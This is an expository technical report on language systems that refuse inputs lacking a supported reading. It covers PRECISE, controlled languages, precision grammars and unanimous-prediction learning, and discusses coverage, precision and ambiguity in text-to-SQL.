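# Parse-or-refuse design: language systems that decline when an input has no supported reading

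## What a reading is and what can be missing from it

A language system with a parse-or-refuse design either derives an input's meaning from known structure and known facts or returns no interpretation. Most present-day systems instead produce an answer to nearly any input, and some then withhold the answer if it looks doubtful. The design comes from natural language interfaces to databases, programs that let people type a question in English and get an answer from stored records. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, trace prototypes back to the late 1960s and early 1970s. The best known of that period, Lunar, answered questions about chemical analyses of moon rocks.

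Databases run queries in a formal language, usually SQL, so an English sentence must be translated before a database can use it. Semantic parsing translates ordinary language into a formal expression that a machine can execute, and it is usually called text-to-SQL when the expression is SQL. The output of semantic parsing is a *reading*, an interpretation of the input exact enough to act on. A *parse* is the derivation of a reading by explicit rules, or the structure those rules build.

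Androutsopoulos and colleagues work through the question "which rock contains magnesium". A grammar groups "which rock" into a noun phrase and "contains magnesium" into a verb phrase. Mapping rules then turn each word into a fragment of a query ("which" becomes "for every X", "rock" becomes a test that X is a rock) and join the fragments by following the tree. The finished query prints every X that is a rock and contains magnesium, and each part of the query traces back to a part of the sentence. If the grammar has no rule for a construction, the derivation stops without producing a query.

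Language models removed that stopping point. A model that writes SQL tends to produce a query for any question, and a common definition of the task allows no other output. *SQLens* (2025), which presents a tool for finding errors in generated queries, defines a text-to-SQL algorithm as a function that takes a question, a database and optional background knowledge and generates a query. In parse-or-refuse design, the possible outputs are all the readings the system can express plus "no reading", which is an ordinary result and not a crash.

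### A database of states and cities

A database with two tables is enough to show what can go wrong. The table States holds a name, a population and an area in square miles:

| name | population | area |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 11.8 million | 44,800 |
| Illinois | 12.8 million | 57,900 |
| Washington | 7.7 million | 71,300 |

The table Cities holds a name, the state in which the city lies, and a population:

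| name | state | population |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Ohio | 0.37 million |
| Columbus | Ohio | 0.91 million |
| Chicago | Illinois | 2.7 million |

The question "What is the population of Ohio?" has the reading `SELECT population FROM States WHERE name = 'Ohio'`, which returns 11.8 million. The reading also has *grounding*, meaning that each part links to something in the database (or, in other applications, in a document or a scene). "Population" links to a column, and "Ohio" links to a value in the name column of States. "Ohio" also occurs in the state column of Cities, which has its own population column, so a system with looser rules could list the populations of Ohio's cities instead. A rule that "the population of X" refers to the row that X names prevents this.

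If the words are scrambled to "the of population is Ohio what", every word still links to the same things as before, but the grammar yields no parse, and a strict system refuses. A looser system could still answer. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe early pattern-matching interfaces in which a rule might look for the word "capital" followed somewhere by a country's name and ignore the rest. A similar rule for "population" and a state would answer the scrambled question. People can often recover the meaning of disordered text, and language models can still perform tasks on scrambled input, as *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes. But when *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled fixed expressions, the models frequently explained the meaning well while failing to restore the original order.

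Designers may choose to have a system refuse scrambled input because word order sometimes determines the meaning. "Is Columbus larger than Cleveland?" and "Is Cleveland larger than Columbus?" contain the same words and have opposite answers. Refusing scrambled input also means rejecting some questions that a person would have understood.

### Unknown words and missing data

"How many denizens does Ohio have?" is good English, and the database holds the answer, but the system cannot interpret the question if its word list does not connect "denizens" with the population column. "Who is the mayor of Cleveland?" fails because the database has no column for mayors, so rewording the question won't help. The two refusals can look identical to the user. Androutsopoulos and colleagues call the first a problem of linguistic coverage and the second a problem of conceptual coverage. When an interface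 does not show which problem occurred, they write, users keep rephrasing questions about salaries to a system that has no salary data, and they give up on questions that would have worked with different wording.

One question can fail in several ways at once. Weischedel and Black (1980), in *Responding Intelligently to Unparsable Inputs*, retell an anecdote in which somebody asked the moon-rock system, "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar did not allow "all" before "your". No rule translated "weight of", and the database held no weights. No rule covered possession either, because the designers had not thought of the machine as owning the rocks. Either "all samples" or "your samples" would have got past the grammar, but the question would still have failed because the weights were missing. Weischedel and Black concluded that a system must state why it could not understand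 an input, and they thought this was absolutely necessary if anyone but computer personnel was to accept such systems.

Later classifications sort the gaps by where they occur in the query. *PRACTIQ* (2024), a dataset of conversations about databases, has four types of unanswerable question: the column to report does not exist, the column to filter on does not exist, the value to filter on does not exist, or the tables cannot be joined as the question requires. The mayor question belongs to the first type. "What is the largest city in Ohio?" would belong to the fourth if Cities had no state column, because nothing would connect cities with states.

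### Two readings, and a state that is not one

"What is the size of Ohio?" has too many readings. "Size" could mean population or area, the database has a column for each, and nothing in the question indicates which is meant. Androutsopoulos and colleagues give the older example of a "big department", which may have many employees or occupy a lot of floor space. The system can refuse such a question or ask the user to choose a reading. *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) describes PRECISE, an interface built to reject questions it cannot map onto the database. When a question has several readings, PRECISE asks the user to choose.

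*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems, defines unanswerable and ambiguous questions by how many readings they have. It considers the set of valid queries that correctly answer a question on a particular database, given background knowledge. If the set is empty, the question is unanswerable. If it has two or more members, the question is ambiguous. Two queries count as different only if some possible state of the database would make their results differ. Writing the same SQL in another style therefore does not create a new reading, but population and area would remain two readings even if the two numbers happened to be equal.

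Some questions that do not look ambiguous are ambiguous under this definition. "Which cities are large?" does not set a threshold for "large", and each possible threshold gives a different query. "What is the population of my state?" has one valid query for each state the asker might live in. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten language models, which classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When a model did classify a question as ambiguous, it usually identified the kind of ambiguity correctly, which suggests that the difficulty is mostly in detecting ambiguity.

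"What is the population of the state of Chicago?" has a false premise because it assumes that Chicago is a state. The sentence is grammatical, "state" links to the table States, and "Chicago" occurs in the database, though only as a city. A system that checks column names but not values will produce `SELECT population FROM States WHERE name = 'Chicago'`, which runs without error but returns an empty table. Weischedel and Black wanted systems to test such assumptions against the stored facts and print the false one. This would help the user, because an empty table could also mean that Chicago is a state whose population nobody has recorded.

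### A grounded reading can still be the wrong one

Suppose a user asks "What is the population of Washington?" and means the capital. The sentence parses, every word links to something, and the database supports exactly one reading, because the States table contains Washington the state and neither table contains the city. The system returns 7.7 million, which is wrong for this user even though no check on structure or grounding has failed. Under the *ABISS* definition, the set of queries that correctly answer the question is empty, but the system can inspect only the set of readings it can derive, which has one member.

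The error has a long history. Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that a pattern-matching interface, given "titles of employees in los angeles", listed the state in which each employee worked because it had matched "in" to the postal code of Indiana. Researchers now call such cases semantic errors: the query runs but does not answer the question. In an example from *TAHOE* (2026), the query kept a single top row although the user wanted ties included. In one from *SQLens*, the query returned 0 where the right answer was 26.

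Letting the model try again does not fix errors of this kind. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction with Claude Opus 4.6 fixed all but one of the errors that had stopped queries from running, excluding timeouts, but it did not fix the semantic errors. A query that refers to a nonexistent column produces an error message the model can work from, but a query that runs and returns the wrong rows produces no message.

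### Coverage, precision and calibration

*Coverage* and *precision* describe how a system that can refuse performs. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it returns a reading or answer, and precision is the share of those readings or answers that are correct. If one system receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 76 right, its coverage is 80% and its precision is 76/80, or 95%. A second system that answers all 100 and gets 85 right has 100% coverage and 85% precision. The second gives nine more correct answers and eleven more wrong ones (15 against 4), and a buyer cannot choose between the two systems on either measure alone. Precision alone is also easy to inflate, because a system that correctly answers one very easy question and refuses the other 99 scores 100%.

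Papers use different terms for these measures. Popescu and colleagues use "recall" for what this report calls coverage. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) call precision as defined above "reliable accuracy" and use "abstention precision" for the share of refusals that were warranted. If 12 of the first system's 20 refusals concerned questions with no answer and the other 8 were over-refusals, meaning refusals of questions it could have handled, its abstention precision is 60%, regardless of how it did on the questions it answered.

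*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. If a system gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, about 40 should be correct; if only 30 are, it is overconfident. Even when a system is well calibrated, its confidence scores may not help decide which answers to withhold. For example, a system that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

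### Abstention and the refusal of harmful requests

*Abstention* means returning no reading or answer, for whatever reason. In work on language models, however, "refusal" often means turning down a dangerous request, and Wen and colleagues put both under one heading. Their framework separates three grounds for abstaining: the query may not be answerable, the model may have too little confidence in its response, or the query or response may conflict with human values. For an input x and a candidate response y, they write these as functions a(x), c(x, y) and h(x, y), each between 0 and 1, with a version of h that looks at the input alone. The refusal function r is then

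- r(x, y) = 1, full abstention, if any of the three is 0;
- r(x, y) = 0, a plain answer, if all three are 1;
- r(x, y) = M(a, c, h) otherwise, where the designer picks M, for instance a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

The mayor question is harmless, but it scores 0 on answerability against the toy database. A request for a stranger's home address, put to a database with an address column, parses and grounds without difficulty, yet a system might still have good reason to decline it. Parse-or-refuse design declines inputs that lack a supported reading, so it offers no protection against requests like the second.

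The two also appear to be separate inside language models. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave eleven models mathematics and code prompts, some of which had no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In a model's internal state before it wrote anything, a single direction (one fixed weighting of the numbers in that state) separated the impossible prompts from the rest with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average cosine between this direction and the one that governs refusal of harmful requests was 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. It rises to 0.240 when the parts of the state that mostly reflect topic and format are included, so the separation is not total. But the models rarely used ordinary refusal language on the impossible prompts, and often simply gave an answer. This evidence gives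 little reason to expect that a model trained to decline dangerous requests will also abstain when a question has no answer.

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes two methods of abstaining for reasons unrelated to harm. In *structural abstention*, the system applies a checkable rule and refuses if structure or grounding is absent, without estimating its confidence. In *statistical abstention*, the system produces a candidate answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and withholds it if the estimate falls below a threshold.

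## Refusing when the words do not map onto the database

PRECISE, the database interface from the University of Washington, is an early and unusually strict case of structural abstention. It answers only if it can account for every word in the question. Popescu and colleagues defended this strictness by asking readers to imagine a computer mouse that usually responds correctly to a click but occasionally sends the user to a random location. They expected people to react even worse to an interface that wrongly listed a restaurant as open on a Sunday. Wu makes the same choice in a 2026 system, but uses a pool of question templates instead of PRECISE's mapping rules.

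### Tokens, attachment and valid mappings

PRECISE treats a database as a collection of relations (tables), attributes (columns) and values (column entries). A *lexicon* connects English words to these elements. PRECISE builds it by splitting each element's name into words, reducing the words to their stems, and adding synonyms from WordNet, a general-purpose database of English word senses. This produces a list of *tokens*, each a set of word stems that matches one or more database elements. In a database of job advertisements, {require, experience} and {need, experience} both match the column Required Experience. Words such as "the" and "a" belong to a fixed list of markers that contribute nothing to the query.

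PRECISE strips the markers from a question and looks for a *complete tokenization*, a set of tokens in which every remaining word appears exactly once. "Price" alone could refer to the breakfast, lunch or dinner price column, but in "price of breakfast" the only token that fits is {price, breakfast}. If the lexicon lacks a word, no complete tokenization exists and PRECISE refuses, as it would with "denizens" in the question about Ohio. It refuses because a single unknown word can change a question's meaning. A system that skipped the unknown word in "Which cities in Ohio have subways?" would list every city in Ohio.

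PRECISE also has to determine which words belong together. It uses the Charniak parser, a separate statistical program that assigns a grammatical tree to a sentence. In "What are the capitals of the US states?", the tree shows that "capitals" attaches to "states". PRECISE reduces the tree to an *attachment function*, which returns true or false for each pair of tokens.

A *valid mapping* from tokens to database elements meets four conditions:

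- Each token matches one database element, and no two tokens share an element.
- Each token that names a column pairs with its own value token. The value must belong to that column, and the two tokens must be attached.
- A value can appear without a word for its column, in which case PRECISE supplies the column. It can use each column only once.
- Each token that names a table is attached to a column token or value token that belongs to the table.

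A question word counts as a value token that stands for the unknown entries the user wants to see. In "What French restaurants are located downtown?", "French" is a value in the Cuisine column, which the user doesn't name, while "located" refers to the column containing "downtown".

A question is *semantically tractable*, relative to a lexicon and an attachment function, if it has a complete tokenization that contains a question word, repeats no token and has at least one valid mapping. Popescu and colleagues simplified this definition for exposition. The program also handles some questions with repeated tokens, negation, or operations such as counting.

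### Why HP must be the company

The paper's main example is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", asked of a table named Job with the columns Description, Platform and Company. The tokens are "what", "HP", "job", "Unix" and "system". "Job" refers to the table, and "system" refers to the Platform column because the lexicon lists "system" and "platform" as synonyms. The other three are value tokens. "Unix" occurs only as a platform, but "HP" occurs as both a company and a platform.

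PRECISE resolves the ambiguity by treating the mapping as a maximum-flow problem, in which the goal is to find the most that can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Each value token sends one unit into the network. The unit passes through a matching database value and then through that value's column, which can carry only one unit. It then leaves by one of two exits. Exit E is for columns named in the question, and its capacity is the number of column tokens, here 1. Exit I is for columns left implicit, and its capacity is the number of value tokens minus the number of column tokens, here 3 − 1 = 2. Every value token has a place in the mapping only if the total flow equals the number of value tokens, here 3.

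| Value token | If HP is the company | If HP is the platform |
|---|---|---|
| what | Description, exit I | Description, exit I |
| HP | Company, exit I | Platform, "system", exit E |
| Unix | Platform, "system", exit E | blocked, because HP has used Platform |
| Total flow | 3 | 2 |

PRECISE can match "Unix" to a column only if it reads "HP" as a company. It then checks that "job" matches a table containing the matched columns, and that the parser attached "what" and "HP" to "job" and "Unix" to "system". The result is `SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM Job WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix'`.

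PRECISE reads HP as a company because the other words in the question rule out the alternative. It does not estimate how likely that reading is. If the user asks only "What are the HP jobs?", both readings reach the full flow of 2, and both are valid by the definitions above.

Questions that involve several tables need another step. If the user adds "in a small town" and the database has a City table, a second flow network matches "job" and "town" to their tables, and PRECISE joins the tables through a column they share. If the tables can be joined in more than one way, it writes a query for each way.

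### Soundness, completeness and ambiguity

An interpreter is *sound* if it returns only valid mappings and *complete* if it returns all of them. Popescu and colleagues prove that, given a lexicon and an attachment function, PRECISE is sound and complete for every semantically tractable question. Because PRECISE can also detect whether a question is tractable, it outputs all the non-equivalent SQL queries that interpret a tractable question and rejects any question that isn't tractable.

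A sound interpreter can still mislead if it stops at the first valid mapping. "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?" has two valid mappings, because "systems analyst" may be a job title, or "systems" may be the area of work and "analyst" the title. Such an interpreter would answer one of these questions without indicating that the other exists. PRECISE instead finds every maximum-flow solution, converts each into a query, and checks whether the queries are equivalent. If they are not, it asks the user to choose.

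Completeness covers only the readings that the system can express. In *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE*, Minock and Everling (2015) rebuilt the system from its published descriptions and considered the question "what are the titles of the Clint Eastwood films?" The user may want the films Eastwood directed, the films he acted in, those in which he did both, or those in which he did either. PRECISE can express only the first two. These are enough to reveal the ambiguity, but the menu would still omit what some users meant. If PRECISE could express only one of the four, it would return that one as the sole reading.

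### Tests on restaurants, geography and jobs

Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on three databases, each with several hundred English questions that Raymond Mooney's research group had collected and an expert had translated into queries by hand. PRECISE classified 97% of the restaurant questions, 77.5% of the geography questions and 88% of the job questions as tractable. Some of the tractable questions were fairly complex, such as "What river does not traverse the state with the smallest population?" PRECISE rejected a question about the population density of major cities because the database had densities only for states, and one about the neighborhoods of Chicago because the lexicon did not contain "neighborhood".

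PRECISE produced no wrong queries for the questions it answered, but the two systems compared with it did. One, from Mooney's group, learned from example questions paired with queries. The other was Microsoft's English Query. Both ignored the parts of a question they could not parse and answered the rest. English Query also confused some counties with cities in the restaurant data. It answered fewer questions than PRECISE. The learned system answered slightly more, though the difference was statistically significant only for the jobs data.

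The researchers then collected 70 new questions for each database from graduate students at the University of Washington. The learned system's precision fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE stayed at 100%. The researchers attributed the drop to a change in the kinds of question people asked, which affects a system trained on earlier questions. PRECISE has no such training, so a new kind of question would more likely lead it to refuse. But the new sample was small. Even if PRECISE had answered all 210 questions, making no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level.

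### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns mappings that are valid under a particular lexicon and attachment function. It does not establish that the lexicon is right or that the parser has attached the words correctly. If the lexicon wrongly listed "state" as a synonym for "city", PRECISE could produce a valid mapping to the wrong table. In *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (2004), Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues wrote that PRECISE would misinterpret a person who used a term differently from the lexicon, and could generate extra readings if it lacked some constraints. They called the theorem "clearly an idealization", though a useful one.

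Popescu and colleagues counted a question as tractable if PRECISE returned at least one query for it, so the tractability figures of 97%, 77.5% and 88% measure coverage. They cannot show that PRECISE answers every tractable question, since any question it failed to answer would have counted as intractable. A careless lexicon might even raise the figures, because more words would match something. The absence of wrong queries is better evidence, because a person wrote the comparison queries independently of PRECISE.

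A query can match an expert's and still not give users what they wanted. Popescu and colleagues wrote only that it was reasonable to believe the matching queries captured the users' intent. Minock and Everling give the example of a question about the titles of films directed by George Lucas, which has one valid mapping but may disappoint a user who expects the database to include his student films. The same problem arose with the user who asked for the population of Washington and meant the capital.

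Their replication supports the claim about precision much more than the claim about coverage. Minock and Everling used the geography questions but left out those involving superlatives, aggregation or negation, because the original papers disclosed little about how PRECISE handled them. Of the 448 questions in their results, their version answered 162, or 36%. None of the 162 queries was wrong. The other 286 questions failed for these reasons:

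| Reason for rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| No question word | 94 |
| Several distinct readings | 89 |
| No one-to-one match between phrases and database elements | 45 |
| A one-to-one match, but no valid mapping | 41 |
| Unknown word | 17 |

Many of these look like over-refusals. "Name the cities in Ohio" has no question word, but it is as clear as "What are the cities in Ohio?" The 89 questions with several readings are less of a loss, since a user could have chosen among the readings. If the right reading were always among them, coverage would rise to 251 of 448, or 56%.

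Unknown words caused few failures partly because Minock and Everling had written much of the lexicon by hand. The automatic method gave erratic results. For example, WordNet lists 26 noun senses of "point", one of which has "state" as a synonym, and this causes trouble in a geography database with a column called "lowest point". Minock and Everling also had to link "major river" to the river table by hand. After the replication, they spoke with Ana-Maria Popescu, who clarified the method and how the team had written the geography lexicon. They then reported that a revised version was performing much better, so 36% probably understates what the original system could do. The result still shows how much coverage depends on details that the theorem assumes.

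COVER, a successor to PRECISE, covered 89% of the full set of 880 geography questions, against 77% for PRECISE (Minock 2017, *COVER*). A question counts as covered if the correct query is among those the system returns. COVER returned a median of two readings per question and a mean of 7.59, so a few questions produced very long lists. Without an automatic theorem prover to merge equivalent queries, the mean would have been 19.65.

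According to Minock, COVER's guarantee assumes that the user's picture of the data matches the database, that the lexicon does not link any word or phrase only to wrong elements, and that the parser attaches every word. Extra wrong entries in the lexicon do not break the guarantee if the right one is also there, but they make the lists of readings longer. Minock also tried to extend the system to questions such as "What are the states with the most cities?" and found many cases in which a wrong mapping passed the checks while the right one was missing.

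### When the parser makes mistakes

In the 2004 experiments, researchers tested PRECISE on air travel, a domain where its parser often failed. They used 448 questions that each made sense without earlier conversation, taken from a standard collection called ATIS. Before testing, they added sentence breaks to the questions and removed slips of speech. They also added synonyms and prepositions to the lexicon by hand.

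The Charniak parser was trained on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, few of which were requests to list flights. It treated "list" as a noun. In "What are flights from Boston to Chicago on Monday?", it attached "on Monday" to "Chicago" instead of "flights". With the parser unmodified, PRECISE included the correct query in its output for only 61.9% of the questions.

Popescu and colleagues made two repairs. They retrained the part of the parser that labels nouns, verbs and so on, using 150 hand-labelled questions. They also had PRECISE correct the parser's attachments when they conflicted with the lexicon. In the lexicon, for instance, "on" can connect a flight with a day but not a city with a day. PRECISE therefore detaches "on Monday" from "Chicago" and moves it up the parse tree until it reaches a phrase where the connection is allowed.

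| Parser | Correct query among those returned | Correct when forced to return one query |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 60.3% |
| Original, with overrides | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Retrained | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Retrained, with overrides | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| Errors corrected by hand | 95.8% | 91.9% |

*PRECISE on ATIS* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004), a shorter account from the same year, puts the accuracy at 93.8%. PRECISE was not designed for flight data, but it came close to the 96.2% reached by the best systems built specifically for ATIS.

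These accuracy figures are not comparable with the 100% precision of 2003, because they count refusals as failures. Some parser errors forced PRECISE to ask for a paraphrase and others misled it, but the paper does not report how many there were of each. With hand-corrected parses, accuracy was 95.8%, the same as the share of questions the team had classed as tractable, which suggests that the remaining failures were refusals. For example, PRECISE could not answer "List flights from Oakland to Salt Lake City leaving after midnight Thursday", because it had no model of time and could not infer that the user meant early on Friday.

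The overrides change the basis of the guarantee, because PRECISE no longer takes the attachment function as given. It alters attachments that conflict with its information about the database. This recovered many questions, but PRECISE would still miss a wrong attachment that happens to make sense in the database.

### Controlled languages

PRECISE accepts ordinary English and rejects what it cannot map onto the database. A *controlled language* instead restricts what people may write. Attempto Controlled English (ACE) is a subset of English with a small set of rules for building sentences and another for interpreting them. *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis* (2009) explains that each ACE text has a single formal meaning and that a program can translate it into logic.

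ACE obtains this single meaning by applying a fixed rule. "A man sees a girl with a telescope" is ambiguous in English, because either of them may have the telescope. Bernstein, Kaufmann and colleagues (2005) note in *Querying Ontologies* that ACE always gives the telescope to the man. PRECISE would prompt the user about the two valid readings, whereas ACE allows only one. If a writer who does not know the rule means that the girl has the telescope, ACE will accept the sentence and give it the wrong meaning.

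Bernstein and colleagues built a query interface on ACE and asked master's students for questions about web services that would interest them. They rewrote the 50 questions they received in ACE, mostly with small changes such as adding an article, and the system translated all 50 correctly. In another test, 20 users from computer science and computational linguistics read two pages of instructions and wrote queries for 30 of the questions in Mooney's collection. After the researchers corrected some of these queries into valid ACE, the answers had 100% precision and 90% recall (the share of correct answers that the system retrieved). Neither test measures how often ACE would accept what an untrained person types, because the researchers edited the input in both.

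The Ginseng interface shows users a menu of permitted continuations as they type, so they cannot enter a question outside its grammar. In *Querying the Semantic Web with Ginseng*, Bernstein, Kaufmann and Kaiser also ran the 880 geography questions, as originally written, through the grammar. It accepted 40% of them, about half of PRECISE's 77.5% on the same collection. Precision on the accepted questions was 92.8%, which the researchers thought was probably due to Ginseng extracting only part of the information in a question. The narrow grammar reduced coverage without eliminating wrong answers. PRECISE addresses the problem of partial extraction by requiring every word to contribute to the mapping.

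### Precision grammars

A *precision grammar* is a hand-built set of rules meant to accept the well-formed sentences of a language and reject everything else. The largest is the English Resource Grammar, in development since 1993. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with statistical parsers, which are not designed to reject ill-formed input. PRECISE relied on a statistical parser, so its refusals came mainly from the lexicon and the mapping conditions, whereas a precision grammar can refuse a scrambled sentence before any database is involved.

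Early versions of the English Resource Grammar refused far too many inputs. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tried the July 2003 version on 20,000 strings of written British English. The grammar recognised all the words in only 32% of the strings. It parsed 57% of that group, and 83% of the parsed strings had a correct parse. So about 18% of all the strings got a parse, and about 15% got a correct one.

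Baldwin and colleagues then examined the strings that had no parse even though the grammar's lexicon covered every word. Missing or incomplete lexical entries caused 40% of these failures, and missing constructions caused another 39%. The lexicon might, for example, list "table" as a noun but not as a verb. Another 11% of the strings were "garbage", meaning they were ungrammatical or were just sequences of names and numbers. So about four in five of these rejections came from gaps in the grammar's lexicon or rules, not from faults in the input.

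Two further decades of work closed most of the gaps. Flickinger's *Implementing a theory at scale* (2024) reports a lexicon of 45,000 entries, up from about 10,500 in the 2003 version, and an analysis for 95.9% of 1,993 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The figure was lower for long sentences, at 75.6% for those of 41 to 45 words. The grammar also analysed 94.7% of 14,150 well-formed examples from the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, a standard reference work. It still lacked some constructions, including those in "Nobody move" and "I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat". *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) gives a general figure of 94% for reasonably well-edited English. These later percentages count sentences that receive any analysis, so they are comparable to the 57% in the earlier study,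 not the 83%.

A grammar can accept a sentence without settling what it means. In the British test, strings of 10 to 20 words averaged 64 analyses each, and the developers were turning to statistical methods to choose among them. PRECISE can discard many such analyses because they match nothing in the database. A grammar without a database cannot do this, and it cannot reject "What is the population of the state of Chicago?" because the question is grammatical.

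## Refusing when the training data allow two readings

PRECISE could guarantee its readings only relative to a lexicon supplied in advance. A system that learns word meanings from examples has no such lexicon, and a handful of examples usually leaves several meanings possible. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) proved that a learned system can still be right every time it answers, provided the true mapping from inputs to outputs belongs to the family of mappings the system considers.

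A system that follows the *unanimity principle* keeps every mapping that fits the training examples and answers only when all of them give the same output. Otherwise it replies "don't know". This is structural abstention, applied to gaps in the training data instead of gaps in a lexicon.

### The consistent set and the safe set

Let M* be the true mapping, and let the training examples be pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) with yᵢ = M*(xᵢ). The designer chooses a family 𝓜 of candidate mappings. The *consistent set* C holds every candidate that reproduces all the training examples:

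C = {M in 𝓜 : M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}

The *safe set* F holds every input on which the members of C agree:

F = {x : M(x) is the same for all M in C}

The system answers on F and refuses everywhere else, which gives it 100% precision. M* is in the family and reproduces the examples, so it is in C. If x is in F, every member of C gives the same output for x, so that output is M*(x). This proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, and it holds even if the examples are few, unrepresentative or chosen by an adversary.

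Khani and colleagues also claim the best possible recall. Recall here means the share of all inputs answered correctly, so it equals coverage when precision is 100%. If x is outside F, then C contains two mappings, M₁ and M₂, that give different outputs for x. Both reproduce the training data exactly, so either could be the true one, and any answer to x would be wrong under at least one of them. A system that must be right whichever mapping in C is true therefore has to refuse x. A system that used the likelier mapping could answer more inputs, but its answers would no longer be guaranteed correct.

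### Deriving "area of Ohio"

In the simplest version of the method, an input is a bag of words, meaning that repetitions count but order does not. The output is a bag of predicates, the parts from which a program can assemble a query. Each word contributes a fixed bag of predicates, possibly an empty one, and the output is their sum. Take three training examples:

- "cities in Iowa" gives {city, IA};
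- "cities in Ohio" gives {city, OH};
- "area of Iowa" gives {area, IA}.

The examples do not show which word contributed which predicate, but they rule out most possibilities. OH is absent from the output for "cities in Iowa", so it must come from "Ohio" and not from "cities" or "in". By similar reasoning, "Iowa" contributes only IA. The examples do not settle whether *city* comes from "cities" or "in", or whether *area* comes from "area" or "of", so exactly four mappings are consistent with them.

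| Source of *city* | Source of *area* | "area of Ohio" | "cities of Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cities" | "area" | {area, OH} | {city, OH} |
| "cities" | "of" | {area, OH} | {area, city, OH} |
| "in" | "area" | {area, OH} | {OH} |
| "in" | "of" | {area, OH} | {area, OH} |

All four mappings give the same output for "area of Ohio", although the phrase appears nowhere in the training data and the meaning of "area" on its own is still undetermined. They give four different outputs for "cities of Ohio", so the system must refuse it. The system has no information about English beyond the three examples, so it must refuse even though an English speaker would find the refusal absurd. It would also refuse "population of Ohio", because no example limits what "population" can contribute to the output. It answers "Ohio of area" because it treats the input as a bag of words and ignores their order.

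The same answer follows from adding and subtracting examples:

| | Words | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Start with | cities + in + Ohio | city + OH |
| Subtract | cities + in + Iowa | city + IA |
| Add | area + of + Iowa | area + IA |
| Result | area + of + Ohio | area + OH |

In general, the training inputs can be written as rows of word counts in a matrix S, and their outputs as rows of predicate counts in a matrix T. A mapping is consistent with the training data if it is a matrix M with SM = T. If a new input x is a weighted sum of the rows of S, with weights α, then x = αS, and every consistent M gives xM = αSM = αT, which is the same weighted sum of the rows of T.

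If x is not a weighted sum of training inputs, some change to M alters the output for x but leaves every training output unchanged. So when M may contain any real numbers, the safe set is exactly the set of these weighted sums, which does not include "Cities of Ohio".

Allowing fractions and negative numbers makes the consistent set larger and the safe set smaller. This cannot reduce precision, because M* is still in the consistent set, but it can reduce coverage. All four mappings in the first table give {OH} for "Ohio" alone, but no weighted sum of the three examples produces "Ohio" alone, so the version with negative numbers refuses it.

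### Why two mappings are enough

Khani and colleagues show that a system needs to check only two suitably chosen mappings, even when infinitely many are consistent with the training data.

Suppose contributions may be fractions but not negative. In the Ohio example, "cities" can then supply an amount p of *city* and "in" the remaining 1 − p, while "area" can supply an amount q of *area* and "of" the remaining 1 − q. Each consistent mapping is a point (p, q) in a square whose corners are the four whole-number mappings. Comparing two corners picked at random could miss an ambiguity. For the input "in Ohio", the output contains 1 − p of *city*, so two corners with the same p agree on that amount even though the other two give a different one.

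The algorithm instead takes one mapping from the interior of the square and draws the other at random from a small disc around the first. The chance that both have the same p is zero. If the two agree on an input, the output cannot depend on p or q, so every mapping in the square gives the same output.

With more words the square becomes a shape in many dimensions, but the same reasoning applies. If the consistent mappings disagree about an input, those that match the first mapping on that input form a slice with fewer dimensions than the whole shape, and a random point has zero probability of landing on it. Training requires solving one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Afterwards the system applies both mappings to each question and answers if the results match.

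### Results on artificial data and GeoQuery

The researchers first tested the unanimous system on an artificial language whose true mapping they had generated themselves. The language had 50 words and 20 predicates, and the tests used 120 training examples and 50 test inputs. Precision was always 100%, and recall also reached 100% with enough examples. For comparison, the researchers fitted a single mapping by least squares and had it refuse whenever a predicted count was too far from a whole number. With an unfavourable selection of training examples, this mapping fell short of 100% precision at every threshold they tried. A bad selection could lower the unanimous system's recall but not its precision.

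The second test used GeoQuery, the collection of 880 geography questions also used in the PRECISE tests. The researchers trained the system on 600 of them and tested it on the other 280. They used pairs of adjacent words as the units of meaning, rather than single words, because "largest" means *longest* in "largest river" and *biggest* in "largest city". They also replaced names such as "Ohio" with their types.

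The system recovered the right predicates for 70% of the test questions and never returned wrong ones. It then had to determine how the predicates fit together to form a query. It accepted only combinations that appeared in its training data, and refused unless exactly one was possible. It produced complete logical forms (formal expressions ready to run) for 59% of the questions, all of them correct.

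That is about 165 questions right, none wrong and 115 refused. The best parser of the time had 91.1% precision and recall, or about 255 right and 25 wrong on 280 questions. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable, partly because the other parsers used more hand-designed features. They suggest using both kinds of system together, with the unanimous one certifying the answers it can and people handling the rest.

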